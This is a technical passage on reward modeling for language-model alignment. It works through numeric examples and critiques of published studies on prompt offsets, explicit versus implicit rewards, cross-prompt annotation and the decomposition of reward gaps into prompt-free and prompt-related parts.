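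For example, suppose the hidden state has two entries. The first measures brevity and is 2 for the one-sentence answer and −2 for the detailed answer. The second measures fit and is 1 when the length matches the request and −1 when it doesn't. Under x1, the hidden states are (2, 1) for the one-sentence answer and (−2, −1) for the detailed answer, so they differ by (4, 2). Under x2, they are (2, −1) and (−2, 1), so they differ by (4, −2).

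If all weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, the factor η (1 − σ(Δ)) is 0.05 for the first training step on the record from x1. After that step, the one-sentence answer gains a lead of 0.05 × (16 + 4) = 1 under x1, as it should, but also a lead of 0.05 × (16 − 4) = 0.6 under x2, where it is the worse answer. If we swap the sizes of the entries, so that brevity is ±1 and fit is ±2, the lead under x1 is still 1 but the lead under x2 is −0.6. The record and the training loss are the same in both cases, so the result under x2 depends on whether the pretrained language model represents brevity or fit more strongly.

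Adding another record can correct the mistake, even if it contains neither of the earlier responses. In the case where brevity is the stronger entry, we can add a record with a different question that asks for a detailed answer and a chosen response that provides one. The chosen response has a hidden state of (−2, 1), and the rejected response has (2, −1). One training step on this record lowers the weight for brevity and raises the weight for fit. The one-sentence answer then leads by 0.23 under x1 and trails by 0.69 under x2, so both rankings are correct.

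This limits what we can conclude from the prompt-blind fit. A model that can give each response an arbitrary score can fit both records without using the prompts. A network that must score responses from a few shared features may not be able to, even if no response appears twice. Real networks lie somewhere between these extremes because their hidden states have thousands of entries. If the shorter answer wins in nearly every record, brevity will predict the winner as well as the answer's suitability to the prompt does, and the data will do little to correct a model that relies on brevity.

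Razin and colleagues acknowledge that fixed hidden states are a simplification. Training usually changes the whole network, which adds terms that depend on the architecture and are hard to interpret. In their experiments, they therefore trained all the parameters, and the results matched the theory's main predictions.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

Explicit reward models differ from the implicit reward that DPO computes from a language model's own probabilities, even when both start from the same language model and use the same records and loss. The effect of a training step on an implicit reward depends on the tokens in the responses as well as on the hidden states. When training raises the reward of a chosen response, the tokens it shares with other responses help raise their rewards too, but a paraphrase that uses different tokens can lose reward.

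Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for single-token responses, again with fixed hidden states. The implicit model fits the training records perfectly but ranks pairs of new tokens with an accuracy of exactly 50%, however long it trains. This is because training never changes the difference between the rewards of two tokens absent from the training data. The explicit model eventually ranks a new pair correctly whenever the widest-margin boundary between chosen and rejected hidden states in the training data would do so.

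Implicit reward models do better on new prompts when the responses are already known. Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, these models can generalize well to unseen prompts if the responses are the same as in training. With single-token responses, the reward gap between two known tokens depends on the prompt's hidden state, so it can change sign from one prompt to another.

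In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, and the chosen response was always one that agrees. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these original responses perfectly, even under new prompts. On paraphrases of the responses, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

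This result is strong evidence about paraphrases, but it gives no evidence about whether the models use the prompt. Responses that agree are preferred under every prompt in the experiment, so a model that ignored the prompt but recognized agreement would also score perfectly.

The other experiments used ordinary preference data and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. UltraFeedback is a large collection of general prompts, and RewardMATH contains mathematical problems. These are the average accuracies:

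| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, with responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General prompts and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

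The explicit models do much better than the implicit models when the wording changes, as the theory predicts, but they still lose almost 9 points when the UltraFeedback responses are reworded or translated. The implicit models are 10 points better on mathematics and code, which Razin and colleagues do not explain. The models trained on mathematics rank 97% of held-out mathematical pairs correctly but are close to chance on everything else.

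Lin and colleagues had measured the difference a year earlier but did not explain it. They trained both kinds of model on one dataset and tested them on five others. The explicit models were more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on familiar data and over 90% on unfamiliar data. On unfamiliar data, the implicit models were less accurate by 3 points on average and 7 at most. Both kinds were less accurate on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. An explicit model built on Gemma-2B and trained on UltraFeedback fell from 77.5% to 65.6%, and the implicit model fell from 74.8% to 62.0%.

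The difference carried over to policy training. After two rounds of iterative DPO, a policy trained with explicit rewards won 13.9% of comparisons with GPT-4, while a policy trained with implicit rewards won 11.1%.

### New prompts and new responses

Early work on reward models considered unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses separately. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that accuracy falls when either the prompt or the response differs from the training data, and falls further when the response does. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports the same pattern. One reward model ranked 72.3% of familiar pairs correctly, but 65.7% when random words replaced some of the words in the responses and 70.3% when the prompts were translated into other languages.

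Accuracy drops only slightly with translated prompts. This could be because the model processes the translations correctly, or because it makes little use of prompts in any language. The accuracy of a model that ignored prompts would not drop, so stable accuracy when the prompts change is not evidence that a model uses them.

Lin and colleagues tested what they called prompt shift and response shift separately. For prompt shift, they trained models on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same annotators. For response shift, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had versions of Llama 3 write new responses, which GPT-4 then labelled. Explicit models did better than implicit ones under both shifts. But each news article came with its own summaries, so the prompt shift also changed the responses and didn't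 test the same two summaries under different prompts.

Hong and colleagues divided the cases more finely. They trained reward models on one pair of UltraFeedback responses per prompt, with another reward model, ArmoRM, supplying all the labels in place of human annotators. They then measured how well the trained models agreed with ArmoRM in four scenarios:

- In-domain: the same prompts as in training, with two further responses from the same group of language models.
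- Prompt-disjoint: new prompts, with responses from that same group.
- Response-disjoint: the training prompts, with responses from four language models outside the group.
- Mutual-disjoint: new prompts, with responses from those four outside models.

Hong and colleagues measured in-domain performance as the percentage of pairs ranked correctly. For the other scenarios, which have four responses per prompt, they used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relation.

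The following table gives the results for four base models. The number before each slash is for the standard Bradley-Terry loss, and the number after it is for the same loss with a regularizer (an added penalty) that Hong and colleagues propose.

| Base model | In-domain (accuracy) | Prompt-disjoint (τ) | Response-disjoint (τ) | Mutual-disjoint (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.813 / 0.813 | 0.616 / 0.620 | 0.512 / 0.525 | 0.507 / 0.521 |
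| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.842 / 0.842 | 0.684 / 0.685 | 0.560 / 0.562 | 0.557 / 0.557 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.848 / 0.849 | 0.679 / 0.702 | 0.620 / 0.640 | 0.609 / 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.850 / 0.854 | 0.705 / 0.720 | 0.592 / 0.599 | 0.587 / 0.611 |

To compare τ with accuracy, we can convert it to the share of pairs in the same order, which is (1 + τ)/2 if there are no ties. A τ of 0.705 therefore means the Qwen2.5 3B model ordered 85.3% of pairs correctly under new prompts, compared with 85.0% in-domain. All four models trained with the standard loss stay within one percentage point of their in-domain accuracy when only the prompts are new.

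Responses from outside models lower τ much more. On new prompts, τ for the Qwen2.5 3B model falls from 0.705 to 0.587 when outside models write the responses. Hong and colleagues conclude that preference data should include responses from many different language models.

Part of this fall may come from harder comparisons. The original group ranges from GPT-4 to weak early models such as Alpaca-7B, so many of its pairs should be easy to rank. The four outside models are all small (1.7 to 7 billion parameters), so their responses may be closer in quality. That would lower τ even if the reward model had no difficulty with unfamiliar styles.

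### The batch sum-to-zero regularizer

Hong and colleagues trace the weakness on new data to the length of the hidden-state vectors. The loss always falls as the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses widens. Because the weights of the final linear layer hardly change in length during training, the network widens this gap mainly by moving the two responses' hidden states further apart. The hidden states then vary more in length, and Hong and colleagues argue that the resulting extreme scores make the model overconfident and less reliable on new data.

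Their remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR). A batch is the set of records in one training step. BSR adds to the loss

λ × (average of all rewards in the batch)²,

where λ is a small constant, usually 0.001. If a batch of two records has rewards of 5, 3, 1 and −1, the average is 2 and the penalty is 4λ. Hong and colleagues describe the penalty as acting most strongly on the most extreme rewards. Differentiating the formula gives a different result: the push depends on the batch average and is the same for every reward in the batch. Any restraint on individual outliers must therefore come about indirectly.

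In the table above, BSR improves τ by 0.001 to 0.024 in every scenario. The benefit is larger for the 3-billion-parameter models, except under the response-disjoint scenario for Qwen2.5 3B. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes pairs with subtle differences, a stronger penalty of λ = 0.01 raised a larger model's accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered its accuracy on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. The overall score hardly changed. A policy trained with a BSR reward model wrote responses 39% shorter than one trained with a standard reward model and had a slightly higher win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark (9.0% against 8.4%).

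BSR does not make a model use the prompt. The prompt-blind model with scores of +M and −M has an average reward of zero in every batch, so its penalty is zero. BSR also leaves most of the prompt offset free. It constrains the average reward over each batch rather than under each prompt, so one prompt's rewards can all be high if another's are low.

The four scenarios don't test whether a model uses the prompt either, because every response in them answers the prompt it appears under. A reward model that had learned to recognize good writing could therefore do well on new prompts without using them. Mao and colleagues moved response pairs to other prompts and found that a leading model's reward gaps stayed centred on their original values.

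## What comparisons within one prompt and across prompts can reveal

Annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt. These comparisons show how the responses to a prompt rank, but not whether a response to one prompt deserves a higher reward than a response to a different prompt. Comparisons across prompts can show this, but they don't show whether a preference reverses when the prompt changes unless annotators see the same response under more than one prompt.

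### Why the level of a reward is arbitrary

Adding a prompt offset f(x) to any reward function r gives a new reward function, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). The offset cancels in the reward gap between any two responses to x, so r and r′ give the same preference probabilities and the same training loss on any set of within-prompt comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* includes this result as a proposition.

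The converse also holds. Suppose that r and r′ give the same probability for every pair of responses under every prompt. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so their reward gaps must be equal too. Choose one reference response y0 for each prompt. Then r′(x, y) − r′(x, y0) = r(x, y) − r(x, y0), which we can rearrange as

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + [r′(x, y0) − r(x, y0)].

The term in square brackets doesn't depend on y, so it is a prompt offset. Even unlimited comparisons within prompts therefore leave one unknown constant for each prompt.

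Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use this fact in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced DPO. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and prove that equivalent functions have the same optimal policy. With a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model π_ref, that policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β). Adding an offset f(x) to the reward multiplies this quantity by e^(f(x)/β) for every response to x. This factor cancels when we scale the probabilities to add up to 1, so the policy stays the same.

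A trained reward model still outputs a definite number for every pair. The loss is the same for all offsets, so the network's features and starting weights influence which ones the model ends up with.

### Where the offset matters

In the running example, x1 asks for one sentence about the blue sky and x2 asks for the detailed physics. Response y1 is the one-sentence answer and y2 is the detailed one. Adding 5 to both rewards under x2 has this effect:

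| Prompt and response | Original reward | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| x1, one-sentence answer | 2 | 2 |
| x1, detailed answer | −1 | −1 |
| x2, one-sentence answer | 0 | 5 |
| x2, detailed answer | 1 | 6 |

The one-sentence answer still wins 95% of comparisons under x1 and 27% under x2, but the order of (x1, y1) and (x2, y2) reverses. The first pair's reward is originally 1 higher than the second's, which gives it a 73% chance of winning a comparison between them under the Bradley-Terry formula. After the change, its reward is 4 lower and its chance is 2%.

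This matters whenever a developer compares scores across prompts. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring of the four pairs as training data would keep the suitable answer to each prompt under the original rewards, but both answers to x2, including the unsuitable one, under the changed rewards. A fixed cutoff has the same problem. If the cutoff is 1.5, only (x1, y1) passes under the original rewards, but both answers to x2 pass under the changed ones.

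Two language models' average rewards can be compared if both models answered the same prompts, because the averages contain the same offsets, which cancel when one is subtracted from the other. If the prompts differ, the difference between the averages may reflect the offsets instead of the answers.

Best-of-N selection and GRPO are unaffected by per-prompt reward offsets because both compare responses to the same prompt. PPO uses a separate network to predict the expected reward, and that network has to learn the offsets. Any part of an offset it fails to predict adds noise to training but doesn't change the optimal policy.

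### Groups of scores under one prompt

Some reward models write a critique of a response before scoring it. The score can vary between runs, so training can use several scores for each response. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains such a model on ordinary preference records. "Intergroup" in the method's full name, Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling, refers to two groups of scores, one for the chosen response and one for the rejected response to the same prompt.

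If the model samples G scores for each response, IRPM estimates the probability that the chosen response is better as

(1/G²) Σ_i Σ_j σ(s_i − s′_j),

where s_i is a score for the chosen response and s′_j a score for the rejected one. For example, suppose that the chosen response receives scores of 8 and 6, and the rejected response 7 and 5. The four differences are 1, 3, −1 and 1, so the estimate is (0.73 + 0.95 + 0.27 + 0.73)/4 = 0.67. The critique that led to the score of 8 earns a training reward of 0.84, its average over the two rejected scores, and the one that led to 6 earns 0.50. For the rejected response, critiques earn more when they lead to lower scores. GRPO then makes the critiques with the higher rewards within each group more probable.

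IRPM saves computation by scoring each response separately, whereas the number of comparisons a pairwise judge needs grows with the square of the number of responses. Song and colleagues also describe the scores as comparable across candidate sets. That is reasonable for different sets of responses to the same prompt, because a response's score doesn't depend on its competitors. But adding 2 to all four scores in the example would change neither the estimate nor the training rewards. The language model may already score responses consistently across prompts, but IRPM's comparisons don't enforce a common scale.

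### Two questions about unfamiliar pairs

It is easy to confuse two questions about responses from different prompts. One is whether y1 or y2 is the better answer to a prompt that neither was written for. This is still a comparison under a single prompt, so the offset cancels. The other is whether y1 is a better answer to x1 than y2 is to x2. This is a cross-prompt comparison, and its reward gap is

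r(x1, y1) − r(x2, y2) = [f(x1) − f(x2)] + [g(y1) − g(y2)] + [h(x1, y1) − h(x2, y2)].

Here g is the value a response has under any prompt and h is the interaction between prompt and response. The next table shows which parts of the reward affect each comparison and how the gaps change after we add 5 to the rewards under x2.

| Comparison | Parts involved | Original gap | Gap after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
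| y1 and y2, both under x1 | g, h | 3 | 3 |
| y1 and y2, both under x2 | g, h | −1 | −1 |
| y1 under x1 and y2 under x2 | f, g, h | 1 | −4 |
| y1 under x1 and y1 under x2 | f, h | 2 | −3 |

The interaction accounts for the entire difference of 4 between the gaps under x1 and x2, though no single row isolates it. Comparisons within prompts can therefore establish a reversal without cross-prompt data if annotators judge the same two responses under both prompts.

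Cross-prompt comparisons establish the relative offsets between prompts. Once we know the reward gaps under x1 and x2, one accurate cross-prompt gap determines all four rewards up to a shared constant. With n prompts, we need at least n − 1 cross-prompt gaps to put every reward on one scale. Estimating each gap requires repeated judgments, since a single label shows only which prompt-response pair one annotator preferred.

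Most cross-prompt data contain only corresponding pairs, in which each response was written for its prompt. A prompt-blind model can fit such data perfectly by giving each response its reward under its own prompt. In the example, it would give y1 a score of 2 and y2 a score of 1, which correctly predicts the comparison of (x1, y1) with (x2, y2). But it would also rank y1, the one-sentence answer, above y2 under x2. More comparisons of corresponding pairs would not expose this mistake.

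Showing the same response under two prompts would expose a prompt-blind model. Most people would say that the one-sentence answer suits x1 better than x2, but the model gives it the same score under both prompts and so predicts a tie.

### Learning rewards from few comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model originally estimated the strengths of competitors who meet many times. Public leaderboards for language models are similar. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites a leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model on average. In a typical preference dataset, by contrast, each response appears in only one comparison.

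Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. For the 102,400 responses in Hong and colleagues' training data, N log N is about 1.2 million, but the dataset has only 51,200 comparisons. A reward model therefore has to predict scores from features that many responses share, because it can't learn each score independently.

Sun and colleagues prove that a suitably sized neural network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons n grows, if its training loss is close enough to the lowest possible. They assume a fixed embedding, a list of d numbers that represents the prompt and response together. They also assume that the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding and that few comparisons have a nearly certain outcome.

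The guarantee is weak for large embeddings. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the main term in the error bound shrinks as n^(−(1+α)β/((1+α)β+d)), where n is the amount of data, d is the number of dimensions in the embedding, β measures how smooth the true reward is, and α measures how rare near-certain comparisons are. If α and β both equal 1 and d is 2,000, the exponent is about −0.001, so a thousand times as much data would reduce this term by less than 1%. The theorem shows that the approach is sound, but real reward models learn much faster than this, so it doesn't explain their success with practical amounts of data.

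Sun and colleagues conclude that the estimated reward converges to the true one up to an additive constant. Their bound applies to the average error over the kinds of comparison in the training set. If every comparison is within a prompt, adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards leaves that error unchanged. The constant is therefore the same for all prompts only if some comparisons link the prompts or the assumptions about the reward function rule out separate constants.

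The same paper argues that a reward model doesn't need to predict probabilities accurately as long as it puts prompt-response pairs in the right order. Its definition of "order consistency" covers any two pairs, including pairs with different prompts, which is a stronger requirement than best-of-N selection imposes. The changed rewards in the running example would not meet this requirement, although they select the same answer to each prompt as the original rewards.

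An alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss is to train an ordinary classifier to look at each prompt-response pair separately and predict whether it won its comparison. If both responses in each comparison answer the same prompt, one wins and one loses, so the average win rate is 50% for every prompt and carries no information about offsets. In cross-prompt data, responses to one prompt can win more often than responses to another, so the classifier can learn the offsets too.

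### The case for cross-prompt annotation

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), a longer version of the same work, argues that comparing answers to different prompts produces more accurate labels. It assumes that annotators make fewer mistakes when the true rewards are further apart. In its main example, the probability of a correct label is σ(β|Δ|), where β now stands for the annotator's skill and Δ is the true reward gap.

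Suppose that β is 1 and the rewards of responses to each prompt follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The difference between two responses to the same prompt then has a variance of 2, and about 72.5% of labels are correct. If the average reward also varies between prompts with a variance of 1, the difference between responses to two random prompts has a variance of 4. The share of correct labels rises to about 78%. (Sun and colleagues list these percentages beside the variance of a single response's reward, but their formula gives them for the variance of the difference, which is twice as large.)

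The theorem extends the result beyond normal distributions. It requires the reward distributions for all prompts to have the same symmetric, single-peaked shape, though their centers and spreads may differ. An annotator's accuracy must also rise with the reward gap at a diminishing rate. Under these conditions, random cross-prompt comparisons are at least as accurate on average as comparisons within prompts.

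The most doubtful assumption is that annotators' accuracy depends only on the size of the reward gap. Comparing two explanations of the sky may be easier than comparing an explanation of the sky with a chili recipe, even if the reward gaps are equal. If annotators are less accurate when the responses are about different subjects, that could outweigh the benefit of the wider gaps.

More accurate labels also aren't necessarily more useful. In the example, half of the variance in the cross-prompt gap comes from differences between the prompts' average rewards. Some of the additional correct labels therefore reflect only which prompt tends to receive higher rewards, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to one prompt. Wide reward gaps are also harder to estimate. In Sun and colleagues' error bound, an error in the predicted probability p produces an error in the reward gap about 1/(p(1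 − p)) times as large, a factor of 4 when p is 0.5 and about 100 when p is 0.99. They advise comparing pairs with similar rewards for this reason, but their argument for cross-prompt annotation favors pairs with different rewards, because labels of which pair is better are more reliable when the gap is wide.

### Experiments with simulated annotators

Sun and colleagues tested the idea with six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, LLaMA3-8B and a fine-tuned version of each. The prompts came from two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with about 42,000 training prompts each. Each model wrote 10 responses to every training prompt and 500 to every test prompt.

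An existing reward model, which the paper calls the golden reward model, replaced human annotators. The experimenters converted its scores to labels with the formula σ(β|Δ|), so pairs with closer scores received more wrong labels. The main comparison used 40,000 labels and β = 1, which made 28% of the labels wrong on the harmlessness data and 30% on the helpfulness data. The new reward models were either small neural networks or decision-tree classifiers trained on embeddings from Gemma 2B. Each new model then chose the best of 500 responses to every test prompt, and the golden reward model scored the choices.

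Reward models trained on random cross-prompt comparisons generally selected better responses than those trained on comparisons within prompts. Best-of-500 selection is among responses to the same prompt, so prompt-specific offsets in reward cancel. The improvement therefore shows that cross-prompt labels helped the models rank responses to a single prompt. This is probably because the features that distinguish good responses from bad ones are similar across prompts.

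Two further experiments varied the gap in golden reward between responses to the same prompt. In one, the experimenters ranked the 10 responses by golden reward and compared the middle two. Training on these pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt comparisons helped substantially. In the other, they compared the best response with the worst, and cross-prompt comparisons offered little benefit but did no clear harm. Randomly chosen pairs had gaps almost as small as those of the middle pairs, so Sun and colleagues expect cross-prompt annotation to help in practice.

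The simulation can't show whether people could provide these labels, because a single function scored every prompt-response pair and so gave the simulated annotator a consistent scale across prompts. If that function was itself trained on comparisons within prompts, as most reward models are, its offset for each prompt was arbitrary too. The experiments also paired each response only with the prompt that produced it, so they don't test whether the reward models would judge a preference reversal correctly.

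### Whether people can compare answers to different questions

An obvious objection is that people have no consistent way to compare an answer about the sky with an answer about Turkey. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, collected such comparisons from people. They used summaries of Reddit posts and replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data. For each prompt they picked one of two responses at random, then matched it with a response to another prompt. Annotators from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, chose the better prompt-response pair or marked the two as equal. Two annotators judged each item, and the human part of the study covered 2,000 comparisons, including ordinary ones within prompts. These are the rates at which the annotators agreed:

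| Data | Within one prompt | Across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| Helpfulness dialogues | 70.1% | 68.8% |

The paper's text gives average agreement across prompts as 68%, but these figures average 65.4%. Agreement was only 1.3 points lower across prompts for the dialogues but 7 points lower for the summaries, even though every summary prompt sets the same task. The results suggest that people can make these judgments to some extent, but may not judge as well across prompts as within one, at least for summaries. If the gaps between random pairs are wider across prompts, as Sun and colleagues' theory predicts, agreement should have risen.

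One person asked why a dog without fleas was scratching, and the response suggested dry skin and a bath. Another person asked for a chili recipe, and the response claimed to have no experience of cooking. Annotators had rejected both responses in favor of other answers to the same prompts. When the two responses were compared with each other, the annotator preferred the advice about the dog because it at least answered the question. When both responses had won under their own prompts, or both had lost, annotators preferred one in 71% of comparisons and called the rest ties.

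Bansal and colleagues compared responses that had won under their own prompt with responses that had lost under another, and were surprised that the earlier winner failed to win 48% of the time. Annotators preferred the earlier loser in 19% of comparisons and called a tie in 28% (the total differs because of rounding). They conclude that preferences depend on the context of the comparison. But annotators who consistently applied a single fixed reward function could produce the same result. With the changed rewards in the running example, the one-sentence answer wins under x1 with a reward of 2 and loses under x2 with a reward of 5, so the loser under x2 beats the winner under x1.

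Two annotators could agree on most comparisons and still give inconsistent judgments. A direct test of consistency would look for loops, in which people prefer (x1, y1) to (x2, y2) and (x2, y2) to (x3, y3), but prefer (x3, y3) to (x1, y1). If such loops were frequent, no set of offsets could fit the judgments.

The meaning of the offset also depends on the question annotators answer. Bansal and colleagues asked the AI judge in their study which response better answered its own instruction. Under this standard, an excellent answer to a trivial question can beat an adequate answer to an important one. If we asked which answer was more valuable to the user, the order might reverse for the same prompts and responses.

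Some comparisons may have no sensible answer under either standard. For example, Bansal and colleagues compare a request for a fried rice recipe with a request for help stealing a neighbor's wifi. An annotator may favor the recipe pair simply because the request is harmless. They suggest limiting comparisons to similar instructions, which would make the judgments easier but leave fewer comparisons linking very different kinds of prompt.

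### Training a language model on cross-prompt preferences

Cross-prompt labels create a difficulty for DPO. Its implicit reward contains the term β log Z(x), which cancels between responses to the same prompt but not between responses to different prompts. Bansal and colleagues propose Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), which uses the probability of the prompt and response together:

β log[π(x, y)/π_ref(x, y)] = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log[π(x)/π_ref(x)].

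The last term depends only on the prompt, so it acts as a prompt offset. If both responses have the same prompt, it cancels and JPO becomes DPO. If the prompts differ, training can partly fit a label by making the preferred pair's prompt more probable, which doesn't in itself improve any response.

JPO nevertheless did better than DPO. Bansal and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on about 50,000 comparisons supplied by GPT-3.5 for $100. JPO used the same within-prompt comparisons as DPO, plus a similar number across prompts. Its win rate against the datasets' reference responses was 5.2 points higher than DPO's for summaries and 3.3 points higher for dialogues. Part of this advantage could come from the additional labels, so they ran another test on summaries with the total number of comparisons held equal. JPO won 71.9% of the time when trained on an even mix of the two kinds of comparison,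 4.2 points more than DPO, and 71.7% when trained on cross-prompt comparisons alone.

GPT-3.5 both labeled the training data and judged these results, so the gains may partly reflect its particular preferences. Also, the win rates measure the quality of new responses to individual prompts, not whether the model's implicit reward would rank the same two responses differently under two prompts.

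## Separating the part of a reward that depends on the prompt

There is more than one way to divide a reward gap into Δ_free, the prompt-free part, and Δ_rel, the prompt-related part. In work presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, Mao and colleagues propose a rule for choosing the split. On their slides, they explain Δ_free with the question "If the prompt is unknown, which response does the reward model prefer?" Δ_rel is the preference that the prompt adds.

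### Why averaging the rewards fails

An obvious approach is to average each response's reward over the prompts that might have led to it, and to take the difference between the averages as Δ_free. Mao and colleagues reject this with an example in which both responses have the same distribution of prompts:

| Share of prompts | r(x, y1) | r(x, y2) | Reward gap | P(y1 ≻ y2 given x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
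| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1.00 |
| 99.9% | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |

The average reward is 1,000 for y1 and 0.999 for y2, so averaging favors y1. But the model gives y2 the higher reward under 99.9% of the prompts, and y1 wins only 27% of comparisons overall.

A reward of a million is unrealistic, but smaller rewards can have the same effect. If y1 leads by 30 under 10% of prompts and trails by 1 under the rest, its average lead is 2.1, yet it wins only 34% of comparisons. A lead of 10 makes y1 almost certain to win, so increasing the lead to 30 hardly changes the preference but triples its contribution to the average.

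Averaging also goes wrong when the two responses come from different prompts, because the difference between their averages depends on the arbitrary prompt offsets.

Subtracting each prompt's average reward would remove the offsets, but the gaps in the table would still be 1,000,000 and −1. The subtraction can also discard information about quality, which the offsets of trained models evidently carry even though the usual loss doesn't require them to. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt, then selected the top 30% of a pool. Rankings within each prompt stayed the same, but the average helpfulness rating of the selected responses fell for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale.

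### Preference labels and mutual information

Mao and colleagues work with preference probabilities instead of average rewards. Imagine drawing a prompt and a pair of responses at random from the data, then tossing four biased coins. Each coin gives a label, which is 1 for y1 and 0 for y2:

| Label | Probability of choosing y1 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| W | σ(Δ(x)) | The model's preference under the drawn prompt |
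| W̃ | The average of σ(Δ(x′)) over the prompts x′ that go with this pair | The model's preference when the prompt is unknown |
| Z | σ(Δ_rel(x)) | The prompt-related part of the preference |
| Z̃ | σ(Δ_free) | The prompt-free part of the preference |

In the running example, x1 is a request for one sentence on why the sky is blue, and x2 is a request for the detailed physics. If the two prompts are equally likely, W gives the one-sentence answer a 0.95 probability of being chosen under x1 and 0.27 under x2. W̃ gives it a probability of 0.61 under both.

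Entropy, H, measures how uncertain a label is. For a label that equals 1 with probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin, 0.29 bits when p is 0.95, and zero when the label is certain. The mutual information of two labels A and B is

MI(A ‖ B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B),

where H(A, B) is the entropy of the two labels taken together. Two independent fair coins have a joint entropy of 2 bits, so their mutual information is zero. If B always copies A, the joint entropy is only 1 bit and the mutual information is 1 bit. Mutual information is zero exactly when the labels are independent, so that knowing one is no help in predicting the other.

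### The conditions and the entropy objective

Mao and colleagues require a split of the reward gap to satisfy

MI(Z ‖ W̃) = 0 and MI(Z̃ ‖ W̃) = MI(Z̃ ‖ W).

The left equation keeps prompt-free preference out of Δ_rel. Knowing W̃, the model's preference without a prompt, must not help predict the label that Δ_rel produces. The right equation keeps the prompt out of Δ_free. The label that Δ_free produces must be no more informative about the preference under the actual prompt than about the preference without one.

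A useless split also satisfies both equations. If Δ_rel is infinitely large and Δ_free is infinitely negative for every prompt and pair, then Z is always 1 and Z̃ is always 0. A constant has zero mutual information with any variable, so every mutual information term in the two equations is zero. Mao and colleagues exclude this case by maximizing H(Z) among the splits that satisfy both equations, since a constant Z has the lowest possible entropy, zero.

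### What the two theorems establish

Theorem 1 deals with the equation on the right. It holds whenever the prompt-free reward depends only on the response, r2(x, y) = r2(y). To see why, write out the probability that Z̃ and W both choose y1:

Σ P(y1, y2) σ(Δ_free(y1, y2)) [Σ_x P(x | y1, y2) σ(Δ(x; y1, y2))],

where the outer sum runs over all pairs of responses. Because Δ_free is the same under every prompt, σ(Δ_free) stays outside the sum over x. The expression in square brackets is the probability that W̃ chooses y1 for that pair, so replacing W with W̃ leaves the total unchanged. The same argument works for the other three combinations of labels. Z̃ is therefore related to W̃ exactly as it is to W, and the two mutual informations are equal.

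Theorem 2 supplies the rest of the solution. For any reward model with bounded rewards, there is a split such that, for every pair of responses,

Σ_x P(x | y1, y2) σ(Δ_rel(x; y1, y2)) = 1/2.

The prompt-related part favors neither response on average over the prompts that go with the pair. For every pair, Z is then equally likely to take either of its two values, so W̃, which depends only on the pair, can't help predict it, and MI(Z ‖ W̃) is zero. Z also equals 1 half the time in the whole dataset, so H(Z) is 1 bit, the maximum for a label with two values.

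Mao and colleagues call this the optimal solution, but other splits can achieve the same maximum. Suppose two pairs of responses appear equally often in the data, and each pair has a reward gap of 3 under one prompt and −1 under another, with both prompts equally likely. The condition in Theorem 2 gives both pairs a Δ_free of 1. We could instead give one pair a Δ_free of 0 and the other 2. Z would then indicate the first response 61% of the time for one pair and 39% for the other, which is 50% overall, so H(Z) would still be 1 bit. W̃ would still be independent of Z because it has the same probability for both pairs.

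That split meets every requirement of the objective but treats two identical pairs differently. Requiring each pair to average 1/2 rules it out, but this condition is stronger than what the objective requires. The condition would follow if Z had to be independent of the pair itself, not just of W̃. The algorithm imposes the condition directly, so this weakness in the theory doesn't make the algorithm's results ambiguous.

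### The working rule and how to solve it

Since Δ_rel is the total gap minus Δ_free, Theorem 2 leads to a rule with one unknown per pair. Find the Δ_free for which

Σ_x P(x | y1, y2) σ(Δ(x; y1, y2) − Δ_free) = 1/2.

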